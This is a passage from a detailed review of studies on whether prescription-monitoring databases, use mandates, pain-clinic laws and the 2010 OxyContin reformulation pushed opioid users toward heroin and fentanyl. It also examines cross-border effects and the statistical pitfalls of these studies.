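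The estimated change in total opioid deaths is a rise of 1.4 percent, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 10 percent to a rise of about 15 percent. That range is consistent with either a modest decrease or a modest increase in deaths.

The 14 percent estimate is statistically significant under one test but not another. When Balestra and colleagues randomly reassigned the adoption dates among the states 1,000 times, chance almost never produced an effect as large. Using the ordinary standard error of 9 percentage points, the estimate would not be significant. Death certificates also often list several drugs, so a death that involved both heroin and oxycodone appears in both categories.

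The largest estimate of harm comes from a study of use mandates. *Electronic prescription monitoring and the opioid epidemic* (Kc, Kim and Liu, 2022) found that mandates reduced opioid prescriptions by 6.1 percent and raised heroin deaths by 50.1 percent, or 6.37 a year per million people. In a state with ten million residents, that would mean about 191 heroin deaths a year instead of about 127. A separate study of the same kind of law, *Must-access prescription drug monitoring programs and the opioid overdose epidemic* (Kim, 2021), also found an increase in heroin deaths, according to Balestra and colleagues.

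Kc and colleagues found that stronger mandates, such as those with legal penalties or data sharing between states, cut prescriptions further and were followed by more heroin deaths. The increase was not statistically significant in states with less painkiller dependence, less heroin on the market or better access to addiction treatment. That fits the idea that displacement happens only where people want a substitute and can get one. But the increase could also have lost significance because each group contained fewer states.

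A 50 percent rise in deaths is large for a 6 percent fall in prescriptions. Heroin is far more likely to kill than prescribed pills, which would explain some of the rise. Timing could explain more of it. Balestra and colleagues chose not to study mandates on their own because few states had passed them, and most of those did so between 2011 and 2013, just after the maker of OxyContin changed the pill in a way that also pushed users toward heroin. Fentanyl then spread through the heroin supply at different speeds in different regions. If it reached the mandate states sooner, a difference-in-differences comparison would wrongly attribute some of the deaths caused by fentanyl to the mandates.

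### The counties where heroin arrests and seizures rose

A shift to heroin in a few places can disappear in a state average, so Mallatt looked for one in county data. The study used police reports from 735 counties in 26 states between 2004 and 2014 to test whether heroin seizures changed when a prescription-monitoring database opened, holding mandates and other opioid laws constant.

Across all the counties, the databases had no significant effect on heroin incidents. Mallatt then looked separately at the 80 counties that had received the most oxycodone per resident in 2004, before most databases opened. Many were in New England and Appalachia. In these 80 counties, heroin incidents rose by 1.1 to 2.1 a month per 100,000 residents from a starting level of 2.3, an increase of 49 to 89 percent depending on the statistical model. Mallatt puts the same rise at 40 to 60 percent in the paper's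 conclusion. Incidents with possible dealers (people selling heroin or carrying a lot of it) rose by 36 percent. In the other 655 counties, the estimates were close to zero.

Seizures of illegally held prescription pills did not clearly change anywhere. Mallatt had expected the effect to be ambiguous, because monitoring sends more people to the illegal market for pills but also reduces the number of pills that reach it.

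The pattern across counties is the most persuasive part of this evidence. A national wave of cheap heroin would have raised heroin crime in many kinds of county, but there is less reason to expect it to follow both the dates of state databases and the local supply of oxycodone in 2004. However, police records measure policing as well as drug use. Mallatt controlled for the number of officers per resident, but a department that decided to concentrate on heroin would still record more of it. The data are also thin. There were no heroin incidents in 86 percent of the monthly county records, and the main model's estimate for the 80 counties is significant only at the 10 percent level.

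Mallatt found no clear effect of use mandates on heroin incidents in the typical county, which seems at odds with Kc and colleagues' 50 percent estimate. But Mallatt's estimate relied on only 175 counties in eight states, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

In the published version of *Policy-Induced Substitution to Illicit Drugs and Implications for Law Enforcement Activity*, Mallatt (2022) found that state opioid policies increased both heroin possession and dealing. The increases were about as large as those that followed the change to OxyContin.

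### The OxyContin reformulation of 2010

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. Crushing the pill released the whole dose at once, which made OxyContin one of the most misused painkillers in the United States. In April 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. Nonmedical use of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent over the next four years.

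Purdue's change to the pill affected users much as screening would, though nobody was screened. It made a drug they depended on harder to misuse while heroin stayed on sale. The change is also easier to study than monitoring. A state may pass a monitoring mandate because its drug problem is already getting worse, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. Purdue changed the pill in every state at once and was the only legal producer, so dealers could not bring in the old pills from a state with looser rules.

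The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin affected every state, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people misusing OxyContin ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. Before 2010, heroin deaths had nearly the same level and trend in states with high and low misuse. The year after the reformulation, they began to rise faster in the states where misuse had been high.

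Alpert and colleagues estimated that each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. If misuse in a state fell from 0.8 to 0.5 percent, for example, heroin deaths would rise by about 0.9 per 100,000, which is almost as high as the national heroin death rate in 2010. Total overdose deaths did not change, because deaths from other opioids fell by a similar amount.

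They checked in several ways whether something else was responsible. OxyContin misuse predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but painkiller misuse in general did not. The result held when they controlled for monitoring programs and when they left out Florida, which was closing its "pill mills" (clinics that prescribed opioids freely for cash) at about the same time.

Alpert and colleagues also calculated that the reformulation might explain as much as 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is less well supported than the comparison between states, which shows how much more deaths rose in Rhode Island than in Illinois. A national total requires assuming that a state with no OxyContin misuse would have had no extra heroin deaths from the change, and no such state exists to check.

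The reformulation may have mattered less in some places than others. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (2024) suggests that in West Virginia, the general fall in pill shipments did more than the reformulation to shift deaths from prescription to illegal opioids. The study notes that the state received a lot of hydrocodone, another opioid painkiller, relative to OxyContin. Because the study tracks one state over time, other changes in the same years could have contributed.

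The long-term effects look worse. Users who had moved to the illegal market were there when fentanyl arrived. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the areas most exposed to the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and from drugs such as cocaine, and that overdose deaths overall grew.

There could still be a benefit that these studies can't easily measure. In an article from the American Economic Association, Alpert suggested that the new pill might lead fewer people to start misusing opioids, with gains further in the future. The 22.5 percent fall in prescriptions to new patients after monitoring raises the same possibility. A person who never becomes addicted because a doctor didn't write a first prescription won't be included in any count of people who switched.

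### Why users say they switched

*The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* draws on interviews with 148 people in Connecticut, Kentucky and Wisconsin between December 2019 and August 2021. Of the 134 who had started with prescription opioids, 111 later moved to heroin or fentanyl. In rural Kentucky, only 9 of 20 did.

That is 83 percent overall, but it is weak evidence of how many refused patients switch. The interviewers recruited people at treatment centers and at services for drug users, then asked them to refer others. Everyone had used heroin or fentanyl, or misused prescription opioids, in the previous six months, so a patient who lost a prescription in 2013 and stopped using opioids could not have taken part.

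The interviews are more useful for understanding how the switch happened. Many participants who had taken opioids for years described doctors ending their prescriptions abruptly. One man in rural Connecticut felt so sick as his dose came down that he went to a detox center, where he took buprenorphine, a drug used to treat opioid dependence. When his doctor found out, she stopped prescribing his pills. A woman in the same state told her doctors that she was abusing Percocet. They moved her to Tylenol and Motrin, and she began buying drugs on the street to avoid withdrawal.

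Both lost their pills because they had looked for help, and neither mentioned a database. Doctors were becoming more cautious at the time for several reasons, including news coverage and disciplinary action against colleagues who overprescribed. Participants remembered pills becoming scarcer gradually, from about 2010 to 2016. This makes the no-anticipation assumption less plausible in studies that give each state's policy a single starting date.

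Price came up often. A man in rural Wisconsin said that street pills had roughly doubled to $2 a milligram, which would make a 30-milligram pill $60. The amount of heroin he had first bought for $40 now usually cost $50. Some people refused to switch to heroin at any price. A woman in rural Kentucky had turned it down from a dealer who was out of pills, because friends of hers had died from it.

An older survey, by Cicero and Ellis, asked a similar question about the OxyContin reformulation. According to Alpert and colleagues, a third of the 153 users surveyed had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had gone to heroin. That is about 35 people, or nearly one in four of those surveyed. Only 3 percent had given up drugs altogether. These users were also in treatment programs, so the survey probably overstates how often users in general switched and understates how often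 they quit.

Treatment might have given more of these patients an alternative. Only one person interviewed in the three states described a doctor who refused to prescribe an opioid and then asked whether the patient wanted to go to a drug treatment program.

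## Weigh the studies that found little or no shift

Other researchers looked for the same move from pills to heroin and did not find it. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs Operational Characteristics and Fatal Heroin Poisoning* (Martins, Ponicki and colleagues, 2019) describes a review of ten studies of monitoring and overdoses. Six measured heroin deaths, and three of those found an increase. Where a study found no significant increase, there may have been none, or the study may have covered too few states and years to detect one.

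### Rules that cut pill deaths without a clear rise in heroin deaths

In March 2016, New York began requiring doctors to send nearly all prescriptions to pharmacies electronically, which makes it much harder to forge a paper prescription or use a stolen pad. In William Paterson University's *Can Electronic Prescribing Mandates Reduce Opioid-Related Overdoses?* (2021), the economists Rahi Abouk and David Powell found that the mandate cut overdoses from natural and semi-synthetic opioids, the group that includes oxycodone, by 22 percent, with little change in overdoses from illicit opioids. The rule mainly stops forgers and doesn't affect patients with genuine prescriptions, so it probably cut off fewer dependent patients than a use mandate would. The estimate also depends on a single state, so it would include the effects of anything else that set New York apart after 2016.

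Pain-clinic laws target sellers, specifically pill mills. Eleven states had meaningful ones by 2018. Most require a licensed physician to own the clinic, let the state inspect it, and make doctors examine patients before starting long-term pain treatment. *Regulating quasi-legal markets* (Mizushima, Powell and colleagues, 2025) uses Medicare claims, federal records of opioid shipments, and death certificates to study the nine states that adopted such laws between 2010 and 2018.

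Opioid shipments to doctors and clinics that dispense the drugs themselves fell by 74 percent. Shipments to local pharmacies, some of which paid pill mills for their business, fell by 29 percent, and shipments to chain pharmacies barely changed. Among Medicare patients, high-dose prescriptions fell by 15 percent and overlapping prescriptions by 20 percent, but the share of patients who received any opioid fell by only 2 percent. Deaths involving prescription opioids fell by 21.5 percent. So the laws seem to have removed an especially dangerous part of the supply while nearly everyone kept a prescription, which left few people with a reason to look for heroin.

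Estimated deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids also fell, but the decrease was not statistically significant, so a small increase remains possible. The same caution applies to an earlier study by Dowell and colleagues (2016), which people often cite as evidence that mandates do not cause displacement. It covered 2006 to 2013 and found that states with both a use mandate and a pain-clinic law cut the amount of opioids prescribed by 8 percent and prescription-opioid deaths by 12 percent. Heroin deaths also fell by a fairly large amount, but that decrease was not statistically significant. Few states had both laws by 2013, and the study ends just as fentanyl was starting to spread.

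### Programs that send out alerts

Most prescription-monitoring databases provide information only when a doctor or pharmacist looks it up. Some programs also search their records for unusual patterns, such as a patient with many prescribers, and alert doctors, licensing boards or the police. Martins and colleagues grouped state programs by seven features, including alerts, rules requiring use of the database, and data sharing with other states. They compared heroin deaths in 3,109 counties from 2002 to 2016.

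For 2010 to 2016, the programs were in three groups. Weak programs had only basic features. "Proactive" programs were the most likely to send alerts and gave the police easier access to the data. "Cooperative" programs were less likely to send alerts, but they covered more kinds of drugs and more often shared data across state lines. Compared with the weak group, heroin death rates were 6 percent lower in proactive states and 19 percent higher in cooperative ones.

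Martins and colleagues suggest that alerts help doctors notice patients who need treatment for addiction, but they had no data on what doctors did with the alerts. Police access could be the cause instead. Proactive programs had made no difference to heroin deaths in either of the two earlier periods. In a companion analysis, the same research group found that deaths from synthetic opioids were 22 percent higher in proactive states than in weak ones from 2010 to 2016. Dealers were by then mixing fentanyl into heroin or selling it in heroin's place, so some deaths that would earlier have been counted as heroin deaths may have been recorded under another drug. The 6 percent effect is small enough that a modest number of such cases would erase it.

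The increases the study found are also doubtful. Opening any electronic database was associated with 22 percent more heroin deaths by the third year. But the model assumes that each county's heroin deaths grow at their own steady rate, and heroin deaths climbed sharply after 2010. If that surge coincided with new databases, it would look like an effect of the databases.

### Crime, first use of heroin, and teenagers

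If many refused patients had started buying heroin, crime should have risen, because users steal to pay for drugs and dealers fight over territory. In *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs, Opioid Abuse, and Crime*, Dave, Deza and Horn (2018) tested this with national police statistics. They found that use mandates reduced overall crime by about 5 percent, including violent and property crime, and that drug arrests also fell. Mallatt's finding that heroin incidents rose in 80 counties could still be right, since heroin incidents are a small share of all crime. But a large national shift to street drugs is hard to reconcile with the fall in drug arrests.

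According to The Rheumatologist, Ali and colleagues found in the national household survey on drug use that monitoring did not increase the number of people starting heroin. Balestra and colleagues found a rise in the same survey, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Few survey respondents have ever used heroin, so a modest change in the real number of users could easily show up in the survey as either a rise or no rise.

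The most striking contrary result comes from *State-level prescription drug monitoring program mandates and adolescent injection drug use* (Earlywine, Hadland and Raifman, 2020), which analyzed surveys of 331,025 students aged 17 and 18 in 47 states between 1995 and 2017. Just before the mandates, 3.5 percent of these students said they had injected an illegal drug at least once. This share then fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about 43 percent, in the 18 states with mandates relative to the other 29 states.

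That is a very large effect for a law about doctors' paperwork, and the confidence interval runs from 17 to 66 percent. The survey is conducted in schools, so it misses dropouts, who are more likely to inject drugs. Before the mandates, injection was rising slightly faster in the states that later adopted them, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The main model projects each state's own trend forward, so if that faster rise had ended for some other reason, the estimate would wrongly count the change as an effect of the mandate. The decrease is probably real, because it appeared in every alternative analysis the researchers ran, but its size is uncertain.

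### Results that differ by drug and by race

Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018*, compared six kinds of state law using death certificates and the claims of 23 million privately insured patients. After use mandates, deaths from natural and semi-synthetic opioids fell by about 519 per 300 million people, a little less than the US population. The increases they report for illicit drugs followed other laws. Synthetic-opioid deaths rose by 380 on the same scale after states gave prescribers access to a database, and heroin deaths rose by 336 after pain-clinic laws. Laws limiting the length of a prescription were associated with 724 fewer synthetic-opioid deaths.

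The largest increase, 1,344 more overdose deaths, followed laws protecting people who administer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The more likely explanation is that states passed these laws because fentanyl was already killing more of their residents, though easier rescue might encourage some people to take more risks. If the method cannot separate the effects of naloxone laws from those of fentanyl, it may not be able to do so for pain-clinic laws either.

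Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, studied mandates to use these programs in 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020. They found that opioid deaths were 15 percent higher after a mandate, while deaths from natural and semi-synthetic opioids were about the same. Opioid deaths rose 14 percent among white people, 23 percent among Black people and 32 percent among Hispanic people. Deaths from natural and semi-synthetic opioids also rose 11 percent among Black people and 14 percent among Hispanic people.

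This contradicts the simplest account of displacement, in which heroin deaths replace pill deaths. Joshi and colleagues mention earlier research in which mandates reduced opioid prescriptions more for Black patients than for white patients, although Black patients misused opioids less. Unequal refusals could therefore partly explain the unequal rise in deaths. So could fentanyl, which was spreading quickly among Black and Hispanic drug users in those years.

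### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that some researchers studied databases and others studied mandates. The table sorts the results by the kind of law.

| Law | Heroin or illicit-opioid use or deaths rose | No rise found |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Balestra and colleagues; Martins and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
| Use mandate | Kc and colleagues; Kim; Joshi and colleagues (all opioids) | Dowell and colleagues (with clinic laws) |
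| Pain-clinic law | Lee and colleagues | Mizushima and colleagues |

Every row has studies on both sides. Dave and colleagues estimated usage at 14 to 25 percent where checking was voluntary. That rate matters for prescribing but does much less to explain who turned to heroin.

Mandates don't always change prescribing either. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* examined 597,455 surgical cases among Medicare patients and found that mandates had no significant effect on the share who left the hospital with an opioid prescription. The estimated change was a fall of 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.6. If a mandate leads to no refusals, it cannot displace anybody, so a study of patients under that mandate could not detect displacement even if it was common elsewhere.

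#### Start dates and overlapping laws

Researchers also disagree about when a law began. Buchmueller and Carey counted ten states with mandates by 2013, while Joshi and colleagues counted two in that year and 36 in 2020. Much of the gap arises because Joshi and colleagues left out laws that applied only in limited settings, such as pain clinics, and assumed that a mandate took a year to have an effect. Arizona's clinic law is hard to date for a different reason. It took effect in 2018, but its penalties and licensing rules did not follow until 2019.

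The dates seem to matter less than the attention they get would suggest. Earlywine and colleagues found that two official sources gave different dates, so they read the legislation, called state administrators, and ran the analysis both ways. The estimated fall in teenage injection was 1.5 points with their preferred dates and 1.4 with the alternatives. Nobody appears to have run the same check on the largest estimates of extra heroin deaths.

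Separating one law from another is harder. By early 2018, states had an average of 4.1 of the six laws that Lee and colleagues studied, and 22 states had all but one. Florida passed its clinic law while police were raiding pill mills, but Mizushima and colleagues still found large reductions in heavy prescribing when they left Florida out. They also found that states with clinic laws were more likely than others to issue prescribing guidelines, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of clinic laws, and less likely to require electronic prescriptions, which would hide some of it.

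#### Fentanyl in the east

Fentanyl reached some states years before others. *Overdose Deaths Involving Opioids, Cocaine, and Psychostimulants*, a federal study of 31 states and Washington, DC, found that death rates from synthetic opioids in 2016 ranged from 0.9 per 100,000 people to 30.3 in New Hampshire. The highest rates were mostly in the east, where dealers sold powdered heroin that mixed easily with fentanyl. Western dealers more often sold black tar heroin, which is harder to mix with fentanyl.

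All nine states in the study of pain-clinic laws are east of the Mississippi River, so comparing them with the whole country means comparing states where fentanyl arrived early with many where it arrived late. Mizushima and colleagues compared them only with other eastern states. When they added the western states as a test, the estimated effect on illicit-opioid deaths changed from a decrease to an increase of 10 percent, although neither was statistically significant. The estimates for prescribing hardly moved, as one would expect if differences in the illegal market caused the change.

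This probably explains much of the disagreement with Cerdá, Wheeler-Martin and colleagues (2021), who studied the same kind of law in counties nationwide from 2010 to 2018. They found that laws with criminal penalties were associated with 83 percent more deaths from synthetic opioids and 159 percent more from heroin. These figures are also hard to believe because Joshi and colleagues, whose team includes Cerdá, later found that overdose deaths from all drugs were 15 percent lower in places with such laws between 2013 and 2020. Synthetic opioids caused most overdose deaths by the end of that period, so total deaths could hardly have fallen if clinic laws had nearly doubled the deaths from synthetics.

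The same problem may affect the studies of mandates that found large increases in heroin deaths. But there is still a case for displacement, because Alpert and colleagues found heroin deaths rising soon after the 2010 change to OxyContin, before fentanyl was common.

#### Bias in the older method

Many of these studies use a form of difference-in-differences that can go wrong when states adopt a law at different times. Take the invented states of Alder and Birch again, and suppose that Birch now passes a mandate three years after Alder. In each state the mandate causes 1 extra heroin death per 100,000 people in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and so on, and nothing else changes. In the year Birch adopts the mandate, its death rate rises by 1. Alder's rate also rises by 1 that year, because its own mandate is still getting worse. A researcher who uses Alder as the comparison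 gets

$$(1-0)-(4-3)=0$$

and concludes that Birch's mandate did no harm. The usual statistical model averages many comparisons between pairs of states, and some of them have this flaw. It can hide a growing benefit in the same way.

Mizushima and colleagues used a newer, two-stage method. They first estimated how deaths would have changed without a clinic law, using only states that had no such law and the years before each of the other states adopted one. They then measured how far actual death rates departed from that estimate once a law was in force. This avoids treating Alder as an unaffected state, but researchers still have to decide which states make a fair comparison. Even with this method, their result for illicit opioids changed direction with the western states. For heroin deaths, the choice of comparison states looks like a more serious problem than treating Alder as unaffected.

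#### Averages that hide a few places

An average can hide a local effect, as Mallatt's 80 high-exposure counties show. Their rise of 1.1 to 2.1 heroin incidents a month per 100,000 residents would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.23 if averaged over all 735 counties in the study, which would be easy to miss in data where most months have no incidents. Studies that report one figure for a whole state, or for everyone with private insurance, could therefore find nothing even if displacement was severe in a tenth of the places they covered. This explanation fits null results better than findings of improvement, such as Dave and colleagues'.

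### When the illegal drug is cheaper than the pill

Mulligan (2020), in *Prices and Federal Policies in Opioid Markets*, argues that the studies should disagree, because whether a restriction on pills raises or lowers total opioid use depends on the price of illegal opioids at the time. An estimate can therefore be correct for 2010 but have the wrong sign for 2017.

In Mulligan's model, opioids come from two sources, and "price" includes time, trouble and stigma as well as money. Buying illegal opioids also carries a one-time cost, such as finding a dealer and getting over a fear of needles. Some users pay that cost and others don't. In the simplest version, total use is

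$$D = F\cdot H(p_I) + (1-F)\cdot H(p_R)$$

where $F$ is the share of users who buy illegal opioids, $p_I$ and $p_R$ are the prices of a dose of illegal and prescription opioids, and $H(p)$ is the amount a user takes at price $p$. A restriction raises $p_R$. Those who stay with pills take less, but some of the others pay the one-time cost and switch. If illegal opioids are cheaper per dose, everyone who switches takes more than before.

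In a hypothetical market of 100 users, 10 already buy heroin and the rest buy pills. Pills cost $5 a dose and heroin costs $2 for the same effect. Pill users take 10 doses a week and heroin users take 20, so total use is 1,100 doses. A restriction raises the full price of pills to $6, and people who stay with them cut back to 9 doses. If 5 people switch to heroin, total use falls to 1,065 doses. If 15 switch, it rises to 1,175. The restriction increases total use if 9 or more people switch. If a dose of heroin does twice as much harm as a dose of pills, total harm increases if 3 or more switch. When heroin costs more than pills, nobody gains by switching and total use can only fall.

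Mulligan estimates that in 1992 a dollar spent on pills bought about five times as much opioid, measured by morphine content, as a dollar spent on heroin. From 2005 to 2013 a dollar bought only slightly more in pills than in heroin, and by 2017 it bought a third as much. Fentanyl caused much of the change. Mulligan calculates that the equivalent of a gram of pure heroin might cost about $50 at retail as fentanyl, compared with $800 as heroin. These prices come from police purchases and seizures, which are not a random sample, but the reversal is too large for moderate errors to undo.

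The gap is widest for people who buy diverted pills. In 2014 and 2015, a gram of morphine equivalent in branded pills cost patients an average of $64 at a pharmacy after insurance, and $880 on the illegal market. Someone paying $880 has far more to gain from switching to heroin, so Mulligan expects rules that mainly reduce diverted supply to backfire more often. A refused compute customer would similarly have to weigh the price and trouble of renting unscreened chips.

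Some of the evidence fits this account. Dowell and colleagues found no rise in heroin deaths in data that stop in 2013, and Joshi and colleagues found more opioid deaths in data that start there. The 2010 change to OxyContin came when the two prices were close, and total overdose deaths stayed about the same at first. Mulligan also compared 48 age groups after 2010 and found that where deaths from prescription opioids alone fell by 1 per 100,000, total opioid deaths rose by 1.8. This is weak support because when a pill user's supply contains fentanyl, their death counts only toward the total, even if no policy led them to switch.

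Two other results fit the simple version of the model less well. The pain-clinic study runs to 2018, well into the years of cheap fentanyl, and found no clear rise in deaths from illicit drugs. Teenage drug injection fell through 2017 in states with mandates. The simple model treats all users alike except for the one-time cost of entering the illegal market, but these two results depend on who the users were.

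### New users and dependent users

People who are not yet dependent have the least reason to look for a dealer. They take few doses, so a cheaper dose saves them little compared with the one-time cost of entering the illegal market. Dependent users, who cannot easily stop, take many doses every week and can recover that cost quickly. Mulligan points out that their total use has limited room to grow after switching, because they were already taking about as much as their tolerance required. For them the added danger comes mostly from what is in the new drug.

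The studies of young people and first-time patients support the first half of this. Most teenagers who misuse painkillers get them from someone else, so a mandate protects them by leaving fewer spare pills in circulation, without any doctor having to refuse them a prescription. Dave and colleagues describe earlier work by Grecu, Dave and Saffer in which mandates had their largest effects among people aged 18 to 24, whose opioid deaths fell by 26 percent and admissions to addiction treatment by 32 percent. After pain-clinic laws, high-dose prescriptions to Medicare patients who had received no opioids in the previous six months fell by 54 percent.

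Evidence on established patients is more mixed. *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* followed patients in Victoria, Australia, after the state made checking its monitoring database mandatory and the national drug-subsidy scheme tightened its opioid rules. Emergency visits related to opioids fell. Visits related to other substances rose at first, which suggests that some patients replaced their opioids with something else. But among people with at least four opioid prescriptions in the previous six months, there were no significant differences from the control group in any kind of visit.

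In the United States, Lee and colleagues found that the share of insured patients receiving drugs for opioid addiction rose by 0.015 percentage points after use mandates, or 15 more people in every 100,000. So some dependent patients went to treatment, but probably far fewer than lost their pills.

Deterring a teenager in one year may also not prevent an overdose several years later. Mulligan found that in 2019, the last year of the data, the opioid death rate was still below its 2010 level for people aged 14 to 17, but well above its 2010 level for young adults and for the whole population. Tighter prescribing may have protected these teenagers while most of the opioids they could get were pills. By their early twenties, the opioids killing people their age were mostly illegal, and doctors could not limit those by refusing to prescribe.

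## Check what happened at state borders

States opened their prescription databases at different times, so some patients who lost an opioid prescription didn't have to stop. They could legally drive to a state without a database and see a doctor who had no record of their earlier pills. This is the closest opioid parallel to a compute customer who rents from a provider abroad.

Stories of such trips are easy to find. Avilova (2021), in *Regulation attenuation*, quotes the journalist Sam Quinones on eastern Kentucky, where monitoring began early. Kentucky borders seven states, and many families had relatives who had moved away for work, so people went to them for pills. The traffic is harder to measure, and researchers disagree about whether neighboring states ended up with more pills or fewer.

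### How a border study works

Take Alder and Birch again, and suppose that Alder opens a database and Birch does not. If refused patients drive over the line, pharmacies in Birch's border counties should sell more opioids, while pharmacies deep inside Birch should see little change. Suppose prescriptions per 100 residents rise from 80 to 86 in the border counties and from 70 to 73 in the inland ones. The estimate of cross-border buying is then

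$$(86-80)-(73-70)=3$$

Both groups of counties have the same state laws, and Birch's legislators did not choose when Alder would act. This avoids a problem with studies of Alder itself, which may have opened its database because its drug problem was getting worse. However, patients who drive past the border to a city in the middle of Birch raise the inland figure and make the estimate too small.

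About 30 percent of doctor shoppers already had prescriptions from more than one state, according to an estimate by McDonald and Carlson cited in Guth and Zhang (2021), *Geographic Spillover Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs (PDMPs)*. If that share held for the extreme group in McDonald and Carlson's 2008 data, which bought 1.9 percent of all opioid prescriptions, the members who crossed state lines bought about 0.6 percent of the total.

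### Sales in border and inland counties

Guth and Zhang compared 1,085 border counties with 1,821 inland ones from 2006 to 2014, when 37 states gave doctors and pharmacists electronic access to a database. They measured shipments of oxycodone to pharmacies, which keep little stock, and deaths involving prescription opioids. Their model is

$$\text{sales}=\text{state}+\text{year}+\beta_1 L+\beta_2 B+\beta_3 LB+\beta_4 NB$$

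plus controls for income, age and similar factors. $L$ is 1 if the county's own state has an electronic database, $B$ is 1 for a border county, and $N$ is 1 if the state next door has a database. As a percentage of average sales in 2006, the estimates are roughly −2.8 for $\beta_1$, +3.7 for $\beta_2$, −7.5 for $\beta_3$ and +0.4 for $\beta_4$.

Border counties sold more oxycodone to begin with, and their sales fell by about 10 percent when their own state opened a database. Inland sales fell by 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. Border counties also had about 14 percent fewer opioid deaths per resident than inland ones in 2006, despite their higher sales. Guth and Zhang conclude that people from other states were buying pills there and taking them home. These buyers can be caught using a database because it records every sale in the state, whoever the buyer is. Once both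 states have one, the border counties' extra sales disappear (3.7 − 7.5 + 0.4 = −3.4).

The coefficient that measures displacement, $\beta_4$, is close to zero. Its standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of about 4 percent in sales in border counties next to a newly monitored state. With a different set of start dates for the databases, the estimate becomes a rise of about 2.8 percent, significant only at the 10 percent level. The paper's abstract overstates its main results by reporting an increase in neighbors' sales as a finding.

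These figures give a rough idea of how much of the reduction in sales simply moved next door. About 35 percent of the people in the study lived in border counties, and databases cut sales by 5.6 percent overall, so the share that moved is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.35}{5.6}\approx0.025$$

or 2.5 percent. The alternative dates give about 10 percent, and the top of the confidence interval for the main estimate gives about 25 percent. Florida is missing from all of this. Researchers usually leave it out because its pill mills distort the totals, but it is also the state that they least expect to have sold only to its own residents. Including it might well have raised the estimate of long-distance buying.

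The results for deaths are harder to explain. Deaths rose by about 0.3 per 100,000 people, or 13 percent of the 2006 average, in border counties whose neighbor opened a database, even though sales there hardly changed. Guth and Zhang had predicted more sales and no more deaths. They suggest that some visitors used the pills where they bought them, but did not test this. Deaths in border counties may also have been rising faster for other reasons. The death rate there doubled between 2006 and 2014, while the inland rate rose by about 60 percent. Most neighboring states opened databases in those years, so the estimated effect could reflect that faster rise rather than the neighbors' laws.

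### Neighbors that improved

Avilova asked whether living near an unmonitored state weakened a database's effect. Each county's neighborhood consisted of the counties touching it and any others whose centers lay within 100 miles. Avilova compared three groups of counties against those with no database anywhere in their neighborhood, using data on opioid shipments from 2006 to 2014 and deaths from 2003 to 2016.

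| County | Opioid volume | Prescription-opioid deaths | Illicit-opioid deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a database, and so do all its neighbors | −20.3% | −17.9% | No significant change |
| Has a database, but a neighbor lacks one | −16.0% | −12.5% | No clear change |
| Has no database, but a neighbor has one | −14.0% | −16.2% | −24.2% |

The first two rows measure evasion. If patients could easily escape monitoring by driving, a database should have reduced volume and deaths much less in counties near an unmonitored state. The reduction in volume was about a fifth smaller there, and the reduction in deaths about 30 percent smaller. Avilova sees little evidence of evasion because the confidence intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals do not rule out a modest loss of effect, and a loss of a fifth is consistent with Guth and Zhang's data.

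Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that counties without a database sold fewer opioids after a neighbor opened one, which is the opposite of displacement. Avilova suggests this may be due to reporting rules for pharmacies that mail prescriptions to other states. By 2016 nearly every state with a database required out-of-state pharmacies to report the controlled drugs they sent to its residents. Pharmacists who had to file those reports may have become more careful with all customers, including local ones. Avilova did not observe what pharmacists did, so this is a guess.

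If it is correct, many earlier studies underestimated the effect of databases, because their comparison counties were improving too. When Avilova compared all counties with a database to all counties without one, the effect on volume and prescription-opioid deaths was no longer significant.

There is reason to be cautious about the bottom two rows. When Avilova tracked counties before and after their first change of status, the results clearly supported only the fall in volume in counties whose neighbors all had databases. The other estimates over time did not match the averages in the table. The comparison group was also shrinking. By 2017, after Nebraska and St. Louis County in Missouri opened databases, no county was more than 100 miles from monitoring.

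Guth and Zhang found that deaths rose next to a newly monitored state, while Avilova found that they fell. Part of the difference probably comes from how far from the border each study looked for effects. Many of the inland counties that Guth and Zhang used as a comparison lie within 100 miles of another state, so Avilova would have counted them as affected. If a neighbor's database improves a whole region, comparing border counties with inland ones shows only which improved more.

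### Electronic prescriptions and the state next door

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from a different law. Some states followed New York in requiring electronic prescriptions for opioids, but a forger could still take a paper prescription to a pharmacy in a state that accepted it. In *The Negative Spillover Effect of Electronic Prescribing for Controlled Substances (EPCS)*, Liu and Kyung (2023) reported that opioid dispensing and deaths rose in counties without such a mandate when a neighboring state adopted one.

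The study's 2026 journal version covers 2010 to 2020, when 11 states adopted mandates. It matches counties bordering a mandate state with similar counties that no mandate had reached, and finds that opioid dispensing rose 7.56 percent in the border counties relative to the others. National opioid prescriptions fell steeply over that decade, so in many border counties dispensing probably fell, but more slowly than in the matched counties.

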